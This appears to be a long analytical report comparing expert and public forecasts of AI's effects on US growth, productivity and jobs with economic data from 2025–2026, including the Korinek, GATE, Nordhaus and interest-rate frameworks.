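Of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted, 147 (3%) completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two of the 69 came from the list of well-known economists. To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to underrepresented levels of experience and continents. Without the weighting, the 3.3% forecast would have been 3.5%. Weighting can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded, such as a stronger interest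 in AI among people willing to spend eight hours on the survey. The researchers also awarded prizes for well-argued reasons rather than accurate forecasts.

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do at the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take an expert a day | Nearly all freelance jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
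| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Partly automated labs improve solar cells or fusion parts | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Management | Simple, well-defined errands | Projects of several days, with suppliers and budgets | Runs a company like a highly competent chief executive |
| Household robots | Unload the dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do it in any US home as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

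An ability counts only if AI is as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's salary. The scenarios describe what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how much people would use it. They gave the probability that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. They also saw that an earlier group of experts had expected 22% of such a panel to choose the rapid scenario.

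On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The slow scenario already looks too pessimistic about software. In it, AI succeeds at half of all day-long jobs, which resembles a time horizon of eight hours. METR estimated nearly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, though its test tasks are tidier than freelance work. A separate expert panel surveyed that month gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than this study's respondents did, but made almost the same economic forecasts.

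### What the groups forecast

For each economic outcome, respondents gave one forecast based on their own expectations and one for each scenario. For the main outcomes, they also gave a low and a high figure for the forecast based on their own expectations and for the rapid scenario, with a 10% chance of a result below the low figure and a 10% chance of one above the high figure. The table shows group medians, with the two groups of AI experts combined. The participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025.

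| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of moderate or rapid progress | 61% | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| Yearly growth 2025–29, own expectations | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Yearly growth 2025–29, rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Yearly TFP growth 2025–29, rapid | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Participation rate 2030, rapid | 59.1% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.6% |
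| Yearly growth 2045–49, rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

In their abstract, Karger and colleagues put experts' growth forecast for the rapid scenario at "around 4%". That fits the forecasts for 2045–49, where the medians of the three expert columns are 3.5%, 5.3% and 4.0%, and the economists' median before weighting is also around 4%. No group's median reaches 4% for the years to 2030.

The economists' forecasts are consistent with one another. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–29 are 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the scenarios' average probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast. That figure already includes some benefit from AI, since it is higher than eight of nine forecasts from government agencies, banks and other bodies. Those eight put growth at 1.9–2.1%, and the ninth, from the White House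 budget office, put it at 2.8%.

The median forecasts come with wide ranges of uncertainty. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist's range for growth is 1.2% to 5.5% in 2025–29 and 1.0% to 7.0% in 2045–49. The range for labour force participation in 2050, 45.5% to 61%, is even wider relative to past changes. The median forecast is a fall to 55%. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall to AI, equivalent to about 10 million jobs, and most of the rest to an ageing population. Yet economists expect unemployment in the rapid scenario to be only 6%. They seem to think that many people who lose their jobs to AI will stop looking for work and so will not count as unemployed.

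Economists also explained their forecasts in writing. A summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* lists slow and uneven adoption as the first reason for modest growth. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Economists also cited trade wars, ageing, falling immigration, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some expected mass departures from the workforce, unrest or war to reduce output in the rapid scenario. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to make scientific breakthroughs that outweigh these obstacles. A few doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant measure, or that the United States would still exist.

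### Essays and forecasts at Threshold 2030

An earlier workshop, Threshold 2030, brought 30 economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters to Boston in October 2024. Convergence Analysis, an AI research organisation, ran it with the forecasting platform Metaculus. Participants wrote essays about three levels of AI in 2030. At the highest level, AI outperforms people at all cognitive work and can replace them in nearly every job. Some essays about that world describe unemployment of 40% and governments paying everyone a basic income.

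On the second day, five groups drew diagrams of cause and effect. Their estimates of quantities for 2030 still assumed the most capable AI. One chain linked the length of clinical trials to the rules for testing drugs designed with AI, and those rules to productivity. A group that studied adoption concluded that the share of cognitive work AI takes over depends mostly on access to the best models, regulation, cost, how much firms trust AI, and how much of their data is digital.

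The same people made cautious numerical forecasts. They expected 9% fewer programmers by 2030, 6% more physicians, a 2% rise in global unemployment and a stable labour share.

These forecasts don't contradict the essays, because participants based the forecasts on their own expectations, not on the assumed scenarios. Someone might think the most capable AI has a 10% chance of arriving, and expect 40% unemployment if it does and 5% if it doesn't. The probability-weighted average is 8.5%, but the most sensible single guess is still 5%. The workshop's organisers took the cautious forecasts as a sign that participants expected slow adoption. Participants may equally have thought that such capable AI was unlikely by 2030, and we can't tell which without their probabilities for the three levels. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for the probability of each scenario and a separate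 forecast for each.

### From public opinion to model inputs

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults through the polling company Morning Consult. They asked five questions about AI and work rather than asking for growth forecasts. They then converted each answer into an input for their model and used the model to calculate the economic results.

The first question concerns eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Respondents said when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional. If someone expects AI to manage *k* of the eight by 2030, the share of the economy's work that AI affects is

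*m = k/8 × 0.95 × 0.62*

The 0.95 is below 1 because people will always do a little cognitive work in person, and 0.62 is the share of all work that is cognitive. The median respondent expected six tasks, which gives *m* = 0.44.

| Input for 2030 | Median | Middle half of answers | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI affects | 0.44 | 0.20–0.59 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
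| Diffusion share | 0.40 | 0.22–0.61 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Automation share | 0.47 | 0.25–0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Gain per task (logarithmic) | 0.44 | 0.09–1.02 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Months to find work in a new occupation | 8 | 5–20 | 6 | 13 |

Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question about 2030. At the median, GDP in 2030 is 8.6% above the no-AI path, growth over the previous year is 5.3% and unemployment is 4.6%. All three are close to the substantial scenario, partly because the inputs that nobody was asked about, such as how fast wages adjust, keep their values from that scenario.

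The spread of answers is more informative than the median. A quarter of respondents gave answers that implied growth of about 3% or less, and another quarter implied 10% or more. Respondents also disagree about basic facts. About 30% think AI saves no time on a task that suits it, while 49% think it at least halves the time. Thirty-nine percent expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 40% say it never will.

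Two of the conversions are weak. The gain per task for 2030 comes from a question about what today's AI can do, so it leaves out any improvement over the next three years. The list of eight tasks probably overstates how much work AI could handle. When cognitive workers estimated how much of their own working time AI could handle by 2030, the median was 27%, compared with 71% from the task list. Using 27% would lower *m* to about 0.17. With the other inputs at their medians, the TFP gain would then fall from about 4.2% to 1.6%, roughly midway between the modest and substantial scenarios.

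### Why experts forecast 3–4% where some models give 15%

Much of the gap for 2030 comes from comparing different periods. The 15.4% in the extreme scenario is growth in 2029 alone. Karger and colleagues' respondents forecast average growth over 2025–29, and 2025 was nearly over, or already past, when they answered. The next table converts the scenarios to five-year averages, assuming that GDP was on its no-AI path at the start of 2025 and would have grown by 2% a year without AI.

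| | Growth in 2029 | Average growth 2025–29 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest scenario | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Substantial scenario | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Extreme scenario | 15.4% | 7.9% |
| Economists, rapid AI progress | No forecast | 3.3% |
| AI experts and superforecasters, rapid AI progress | No forecast | 3.7% |

Comparing forecasts over the same period removes about 60% of the gap between the economists and the extreme scenario, and puts the experts' forecasts close to the substantial scenario. If growth was 2% in both 2025 and 2026, an average of 3.3% would require it to climb to about 5% by 2029, a rate the United States last reached in 2021, as it recovered from the pandemic. The rapid scenario also describes AI at the end of 2030, a year after the forecast period ends. The 3.3% is therefore a forecast for the years leading up to very capable AI, not for an economy that already has it.

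The forecasts for 2045–49 don't have this problem, and the economists' median is still only 3.5%. The boom might have ended by then, and Karger and colleagues didn't ask about growth in the years between. They estimate that rapid progress makes GDP 25% larger by 2050, but they assume that growth changes in a straight line between the two periods. However, economists expect the median household to earn $100,000 in 2050 with rapid progress and $93,175 without assuming rapid progress, a difference of 7%. A huge boom in the 2030s would have left a wider gap, unless almost all of the gains went to the rich. So the period explains much of the disagreement about 2030 but probably little of it about 2050.

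Different assumptions about AI capability can't explain the remaining gap in growth forecasts, because the economists assumed more capable AI than Korinek and colleagues did and still forecast less growth. The economists' rapid scenario includes robots that can do every factory job, whereas Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario has no advance in robotics and lets AI affect only half of all work. But many respondents imagined slower progress in robotics than the rapid scenario describes, so the actual difference in assumptions is smaller than the written scenarios suggest.

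The survey can also show whether economists disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve or about its effects. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that such disagreements are mostly about the speed of improvement. Karger and colleagues divided the total variance of the growth forecasts for 2025–29 by source. Different views on which scenario will happen account for 0.3%, and different views on growth within a scenario account for 16.1%. Nearly all the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty.

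That result is less decisive than it appears, because it depends on how much growth economists expect from rapid progress. A quarter of them give the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter give it 20% or more. That difference in probability changes the overall growth forecast by 0.13 points if rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, and by 1.7 points if it adds 13. Disagreement about AI's progress would therefore matter much more among people who accept a model like GATE than among people who expect AI to have little effect on growth.

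Slow adoption is the economists' favourite explanation, and one of the survey questions tests it. With rapid progress, they expect workers to use generative AI in 24% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024. That isn't far below the extreme scenario, where AI does 30% of all work, and it is twice the 12% in the substantial scenario. The difference lies in what people gain from using it. Economists forecast TFP growth of 2.0% a year, compared with 1.0% in the model without AI, which amounts to an extra 5% over five years. If 24% stands for the share of work done with AI, the equation for TFP gives

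*gain per task ≈ 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.24) ≈ 0.35*

This is a cost saving of about 30%, no larger than field trials find with today's AI, even though the scenario describes AI that surpasses the best professionals. The calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate questions, and hours of use are not the same as a share of work. Counting the work that AI does with no worker present would make the implied gain even smaller. The delay that economists describe therefore seems to come more from the difficulty of getting large gains from AI than from slowness in starting to use it.

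Bottlenecks could explain such small gains, and the forecasts for jobs suggest where economists expect them. If AI progress is rapid, they expect care and service work to grow from 46% of the labour force in 2025 to 57% in 2050, and skilled trades and industrial work to shrink from 13% to 8%. In Korinek and colleagues' model, workers move into the trades because AI can't do physical work. By contrast, economists who assume capable robots expect most people to end up in services, where output per worker is hard to raise. But respondents didn't say how fast the economy would grow if chips, power and care workers were plentiful, so we can't measure how much any bottleneck lowers their forecasts.

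The last explanation is that people are reluctant to forecast anything outside the historical range. Everyone in the study saw a chart of past growth while answering, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to it. Some economists doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. That argument is reasonable for ordinary technologies, but it is weaker when respondents are asked to assume AI that is also unprecedented.

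Comparing the two surveys of the public partly tests whether caution about unusual growth rates lowers forecasts. When asked directly, people forecast average growth of 2.4% for 2025–29. The answers that Korinek and colleagues collected without mentioning growth imply about 3.7% over the same period. Caution could explain the difference, but so could the list of eight tasks. Using workers' estimates for their own jobs instead lowers implied growth to roughly 2.7% and removes most of the difference. The surveys also took place at least five months apart and reached different people. A cleaner test would hide the chart of past growth from a random half of respondents and check whether they forecast higher growth in the rapid scenario than the other half.

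## Checking the models against economic data so far

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). That is almost as fast as in the best year of the dot-com boom, but it is little evidence that the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues has begun. Their three scenarios had barely diverged by then, so it would have been hard to distinguish them even with perfect data on output.

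### When the scenarios separate

In mid-2026, all three scenarios have AI affecting 14% of work (*m*) and a diffusion share (*d*) of 10%. Both then follow S-curves to their 2030 values. If *t* is the number of years since mid-2026, the diffusion share is

*d = 1 / [1 + 9e^(−κt)]*

For the curve to reach its 2030 value, the steepness *κ* must be 0.23 in the modest scenario, 0.51 in the substantial one and 0.74 in the extreme one. The curve for *m* has the same form but a ceiling of 62.4%, the share of cognitive work. The gain per task, *a*, follows a straight line.

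At the start of 2028 in the extreme scenario, *m* is 0.295, *d* is 0.253 and *a* is 0.60. The first-order effect on total factor productivity (TFP) is then 0.6 × 0.295 × 0.253 × 0.60, or 2.7%. The next table repeats this calculation for other dates and adds results for output and the labour share from the paper's first-order equations.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of all work, start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
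| AI's share of all work, start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| TFP effect, start of 2027 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| TFP effect, start of 2028 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| TFP effect, start of 2029 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| Growth of output per worker during 2027 | 1.9% | 3.0% | 6.9% |
| Fall in labour share, mid-2026 to start of 2028 | 0.1 points | 0.8 points | 2.8 points |

At the start of 2027, the modest and extreme scenarios differ by only half a percent of TFP. Ordinary revisions to the data are not much smaller. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which publishes US GDP figures, first put growth in the first quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 2.0%, then revised it to 1.6%, 2.1% and finally 2.5% (*GDP Price Index*, 2026). Its estimate for the third quarter rose from 3.4% to 4.3% in under a month. A change of 0.9 points in an annual rate moves the level of GDP by about 0.2%, so two or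 three such revisions in the same direction would add up to the gap between the scenarios.

Productivity growth also varies a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2027, AI adds 1.9 percentage points to TFP growth in the extreme scenario and 0.1 in the modest one. If annual TFP growth has a standard deviation of about one point, that difference is nearly two standard deviations. Annual TFP figures usually come out the following spring, so the data could begin to distinguish these two scenarios in 2028 and should do so clearly in 2029.

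The modest and substantial scenarios are much harder to distinguish. From the start of 2027 to the start of 2030, the gap between their effects on TFP grows by 2.4 points, while normal variation over three years would add up to about 1.7 points. Even with all the data up to 2030, economists might not be able to tell which of the two had happened if they looked only at productivity.

Other data series should respond sooner. At the start of 2027, AI's share of all work is already 60% higher in the extreme scenario than in the modest one, and a year later it is more than three times as high. In the extreme scenario, the labour share would fall by almost three percentage points in eighteen months. The first-order equations also imply that about 3% of cognitive jobs would disappear in that scenario between mid-2026 and the start of 2028, compared with 0.2% in the modest one. A 3% loss would amount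 to millions of jobs and would almost certainly show up in monthly employment surveys.

### Productivity growth

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). For the second half of 2026, the first-order equations predict that output per worker will grow at an annual rate of 1.9% in the modest scenario, 2.5% in the substantial one and 4.1% in the extreme one. Taken at face value, the third-quarter figure is closer to the extreme scenario than to the substantial one.

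A single quarter can't support that conclusion. RTTNews' *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges Much More Than Expected In Q3* (2026) reports that the first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 was even higher, at 4.9%, and that statisticians had just revised the quarter before it from 3.3% to 4.1%. Productivity then rose by only 2.1% over the following four quarters. That figure lies between the modest and substantial scenarios, but it is a weak guide because it covers nonfarm businesses, whose productivity tends to grow faster than that of the economy as a whole.

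US productivity growth also slowed while AI spread, from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*. If AI were the main cause of the fast growth in 2024, the rate should have risen in 2025 as more people used better systems.

Over a longer period, productivity growth has risen from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 to 2.2% a year since the end of 2019. After almost seven years, the faster growth has made productivity nearly 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate. The first-order equations attribute only 0.6% to 1.3% of output per worker to AI by mid-2026, depending on the scenario, so most of the improvement needs another explanation even in the extreme scenario.

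Using a different method, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effects on aggregate productivity are small so far, and that the recent improvement probably reflects factors that came before generative AI. They did most of the analysis in June 2026. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, thinks a small productivity gain from AI is starting to appear, but calls the signs debatable. These findings fit the modest scenario, but the 2026 figures would differ by only a few tenths of a percent under the extreme scenario, so the productivity data favour the modest scenario only very slightly.

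### How much growth comes from building data centres

Business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in information-processing equipment rose at 37.4%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Estimates of how much of US GDP growth in 2025 came from such spending range from none to 92%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*.

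Most of the disagreement is about imports. GDP counts only what a country produces itself, so statisticians subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on computer equipment from Asia, investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $75 million, so GDP rises by $25 million. Computer equipment makes up roughly three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and much of it comes from abroad, so an estimate that doesn't subtract imports can be several times too high.

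Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, describes AI's contribution to US economic growth in 2025 as "basically, zero". The analyst Joseph Politano estimates that AI contributed about 0.2 of that year's 2.2 percentage points of growth. Tom's Hardware reports both estimates in *AI boosted US economy by 'basically zero' in 2025*.

At the other end, Torsten Slok of Apollo estimates that AI investment added about 1.3 points to recent growth, according to *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026). That would be hard to achieve over a full year. *US-Wirtschaft wächst im dritten Quartal um 3,4 Prozent* (Putzier, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects US investment in AI to reach 1.9% of GDP. To add 1.3 points to a year's growth, AI investment would have to rise by 1.3% of GDP in that year, more than two thirds of that total,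 with every dollar going to American producers. A contribution at that annual rate is easier to reach in a single quarter.

Furman uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the economy without the AI boom. He finds that data-centre construction has raised GDP by about 0.3%. When he includes the consumer spending encouraged by the accompanying rise in share prices, the boom raises GDP by 0.6% and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The effect is small partly because the economy was already at full employment when the boom began, so the extra demand raises interest rates, which holds back other investment such as housing.

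This boost isn't evidence for any of the scenarios, because the model of Korinek and colleagues leaves it out. It could also reverse. Furman's model is roughly symmetric, so if the boom ended and AI shares fell, GDP would fall by about 0.6%. That is slightly more than the gap in TFP between the modest and extreme scenarios at the start of 2027, so a crash that year could hide the early effects of even very powerful AI.

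The 4.3% growth in the third quarter of 2025 is also less striking when averaged with the quarters that followed. Growth was 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, 2.5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2% in the second, so the four-quarter average was about 2.3%. Korinek and colleagues assume 2% growth without AI. Subtracting even a few tenths of a point for the investment boom leaves no growth above that baseline to attribute to AI's other effects.

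### Firms that use AI

The Census Bureau regularly asks US firms whether they use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of firms answering yes to the same question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

We can compare this with the scenarios using odds (users divided by non-users), which grow at a constant rate on an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%. The odds that a firm uses AI rose from 0.22 to 0.28, equivalent to growth of about 46% a year. In the scenarios, the odds for the diffusion share grow by 26% a year in the modest case, 67% in the substantial and 110% in the extreme, so the Census growth rate is about halfway between modest and substantial. If the odds for the diffusion share grew at the Census rate, the share would reach 29% in 2030.

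But the survey asks firms only whether they use AI, while the diffusion share measures how much work is done with it. A law firm that moves from summarising a few documents with AI to drafting most of its contracts with it still counts as one user in the survey. If firms that already use AI also extended it to a third more of their work each year, the odds for the diffusion share would nearly double annually, which is close to the extreme scenario. There is plenty of room for this kind of growth, since Carollo and colleagues find that most firms still use AI little or not at all. The Census figures are therefore moderate evidence against adoption as slow as in the modest scenario, but they are not decisive evidence for or against the other two.

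### What customers pay for AI

Revenue reflects both how many customers AI companies have and how much those customers use AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is its latest monthly revenue multiplied by 12, passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). In August 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, from The Business Times, put it above $40 billion. In September, Axios put it near $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

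These numbers are somewhat doubtful because the $70 billion figure comes from unnamed sources and the Anthropic figure from a single source. A rise from $40 billion to $70 billion in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, so one of the two OpenAI figures was probably out of date or based on a different definition.

The scenarios imply how fast such revenue should grow. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, spending on work that AI does alone, as a share of GDP, is about

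*0.6 × m × d × automation share × e^(−a/2)*

The last factor appears because buyers spend less on a task when it gets cheaper. For mid-2026, the formula gives 0.4% to 0.6% of GDP, or roughly $110 billion to $190 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly had combined annualised revenue of about $135 billion. The match is encouraging but partly accidental, because the revenue figure includes foreign customers and people who use AI at home, and leaves out every other AI company.

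Growth is more informative than the level. Under the formula, this spending rises 1.4-fold a year until the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 1.9-fold in the substantial one and 2.9-fold in the extreme one. Even if we ignore the $70 billion report, OpenAI's revenue doubled in at most about eight months from the end of 2025, which is close to threefold a year. Revenue therefore favours the extreme scenario more strongly than any other series here does.

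That evidence is only moderate. Firms may be paying for AI in the hope of gains that never come, and much of the demand comes from programmers, who adopt such tools unusually early. Investors will also need the growth to last. Tom's Hardware reports a JPMorgan estimate that the industry needs more than $600 billion in annual revenue to earn a 10% return on its infrastructure. Revenue would take about 16 months to grow from $135 billion to $600 billion a year if it tripled every year, and more than four years if it grew 1.4-fold a year.

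### Young workers in exposed jobs

The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use payroll records to track employment in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Their 2025 paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. An August 2026 update found that the gap had widened to 19%, but found no widespread displacement of workers.

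AI is a plausible cause because language models are best at the kind of work beginners tend to do, which is well-defined tasks learned from books, while experienced staff rely more on knowledge that nobody wrote down. In the 2025 paper, the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work and did not appear where they use it mainly for assistance.

But interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and a change in US tax rules made it more expensive to employ software developers. These shocks hit some of the same occupations. Comparing workers within the same firm removes shocks that affect everyone there equally, but firms in trouble often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts beginners most even without AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market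 Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) used Danish records that link AI use to pay and hours, and found almost no change in either.

Even if AI caused the entire gap, the number of jobs involved would be small. If young people in the most exposed occupations make up 3% of all cognitive workers, a 19% fall in their employment would reduce total cognitive employment by about 0.6%. The modest scenario has a similar loss of 0.5% between mid-2026 and 2030. And if employers hired more experienced people instead, the total might not fall.

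Korinek and colleagues point out that weak effects on jobs so far could mean either that the effects will stay small or that the economy is at the very beginning of a more extreme scenario. The evidence on young workers doesn't help much in choosing between these possibilities. It does make it less likely that AI will only ever assist people, which matters for who gains from AI but not for how much output rises.

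### More code, but few extra products

Software is the best place to look for an early effect on output, since programmers use AI more than almost anyone else. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

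On the logarithmic scale that Korinek and colleagues use for *a*, the largest gain in coding (180%) is 1.03 and the gain in releases (30%) is 0.26. Only about a quarter of the coding gain therefore appears in releases. This supports their choice to set the current gain per task at roughly a quarter of what conversations with Claude suggest.

The likely reason is that a release needs more than code. Someone also has to decide what to build, test it with users, fix what breaks and persuade people to install it. When AI speeds up coding, these other steps take up a larger share of the total time, like the weak links Jones and Tonetti describe. Faster coding may also produce more code that nobody needs.

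Flat downloads cast more doubt on AI's economic effect, but download counts measure value poorly. People have limited time to try new software, so better products may mostly take users from older ones. A firm can also gain from an internal tool that no outsider downloads.

This is the clearest evidence for the modest scenario, because it comes from the industry where a large effect should appear first. But it is mainly evidence about *a*. For the extreme scenario, *a* must reach 0.80 by 2030, which would require AI to take over testing, planning and maintenance as well as writing code. The tools in these studies mostly wrote code, so the results can't rule out that AI will take over the other tasks by then.

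### GATE's predictions and what happened

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios are all close to the 2026 data because their starting values came from such data. The default run of Epoch AI's GATE model starts in 2025 with an investment boom that never happened.

| | GATE | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment in 2025, default run | $25 trillion, or 24% of world output | $410 billion of capital spending by four US technology companies |
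| AI investment in 2025 with externalities and uncertainty | About 15% of world output | Same |
| Economic growth | 23% worldwide in 2027 | 2.3% in the United States over the year to the third quarter of 2026 |

The default run overstated investment about 60-fold if the four companies' spending is counted as the total. Adding other companies and countries would not change the conclusion, because even the US forecast of 1.9% of GDP is less than a twelfth of the share of world output that GATE predicted.

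The prediction of 23% growth in 2027 can't formally fail until the year is over. World output normally grows by about 3% a year, so this would mean seven years of normal growth in one. Nothing in the 2026 data suggests that such growth is about to begin.

These misses are strong evidence against GATE's account of investment, which Potlogea and Ho themselves could not reconcile with actual spending. Besides economic explanations for the mismatch, they suggested that investors may dislike unknown odds, copy each other or expect the future to resemble the past.

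The misses are weaker evidence against the other half of the model, in which more effective compute automates more tasks. That half should be tested separately, using the compute growth that actually occurred. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, automation on GATE's default curve doesn't start to rise until mid-2027, so the curve would predict normal economic growth in 2025 and 2026.

Growth data will test the model more strongly soon after that. In the simplified version, output grows by roughly 17% a year as soon as automation starts to rise. If world growth is still near 3% at the end of 2028 and compute has grown on trend, then either the automation curve starts too early or firms take far longer to use AI than the model allows. Distinguishing between these explanations would require evidence beyond growth figures, such as tests of what AI can do on real jobs.

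### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a more general check in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He reasoned that if computers were about to make growth explosive, several economic measures should already be moving in particular directions.

His first argument concerns demand. Computing gets cheaper much faster than haircuts or houses do. If people respond by spending a growing share of their income on information goods, the fastest-improving part of the economy becomes larger and overall growth speeds up. If that share shrinks, overall growth slows towards the rate of the slower-improving sectors. The test is therefore whether the share of spending on information goods rises as their prices fall.

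The second argument concerns production. If computers and other capital can easily replace labour, with an elasticity of substitution above one, firms use more and more capital as it gets cheaper. Capital can then grow without limit, unlike the population. Productivity growth should accelerate, and capital's share of income and the amount of capital per unit of output should both rise. Information equipment should make up a growing share of the capital stock, and the prices of capital goods should fall at an increasing rate. Wages should also grow faster, because labour is the one input that stays scarce.

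Nordhaus found that most of these series failed the test. Productivity growth in particular had slowed. The share of income going to capital and the share of information equipment in the capital stock rose, as they would before a singularity, but so slowly that extrapolating them put a singularity roughly a century away.

Recent data allow a partial repeat of Nordhaus's tests, and the two series that passed for him still pass. The Tribune reports that labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, so the non-labour share is the highest on record by this measure. However, labour's share began falling long before generative AI. Investment in information-processing equipment is growing about three times as fast as business investment overall, so its share of new capital is rising quickly. Its share of the total capital stock will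 take longer to change, because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years.

Productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s, but its growth slowed from 2024 to 2025 and again over the following year, so it fails a test that requires acceleration. Wages fail too, because inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose only 1.0% over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, about half as much as productivity.

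The price test gives a mixed result. Carollo and colleagues find that the data-centre boom has pushed up the prices of direct inputs such as memory chips, but the price of a given level of AI ability keeps falling several-fold a year. The national accounts may miss much of this fall because statisticians find it hard to compare the quality of AI from one year to the next.

AI looks promising on the demand test, since its price is falling and spending on it is rising. But some of that spending is on systems that weren't previously available at any price. The reported revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is also only about 0.4% of US GDP, and much of it comes from other countries. If that revenue tripled every year relative to GDP, it would reach 12% in three years, and the test would be much more informative.

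The wage test is the least useful for AI. In Nordhaus's model, people remain scarce and necessary, so explosive growth makes them rich. If AI could do everything people do, wages could fall even while output exploded. The extreme scenario already combines rapid growth with falling pay for cognitive workers. Weak wage growth is therefore evidence against the kind of singularity Nordhaus described, but not against other kinds.

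The tests also give little warning of an acceleration that starts inside AI research. Nordhaus looked for slow changes in the whole economy, but in the models of Cunningham and colleagues, AI research can speed up long before the rest of the economy does. So although passing most of the tests would be strong evidence that explosive growth had begun, failing them in 2026 mainly shows that it hadn't begun yet.

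### What interest rates reveal about expectations

The price of a thirty-year bond, unlike economic statistics about the past, depends on what investors expect over the next thirty years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2024) that real interest rates, meaning interest rates minus expected inflation, should rise if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

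Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now and may want to borrow. Someone who thinks the world may end has little reason to save either. Lenders must therefore offer savers a higher return. In the simplest version,

*r = ρ + γg + δ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of their consumption, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With *ρ* = 1%, *γ* = 1, *g* = 2% and *δ* = 0, *r* is 3%. If investors were sure of 15% growth, *r* would be 16%.

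Chow and colleagues found, using data from many countries, that long-term real interest rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth. Because real rates were low, they concluded that markets did not expect AI to cause explosive growth or extinction within the next few decades. They looked at bonds rather than shares because faster growth could raise or lower share prices. It increases future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today. The companies that profit from AI may also not be publicly traded, or governments may tax away most of the gains.

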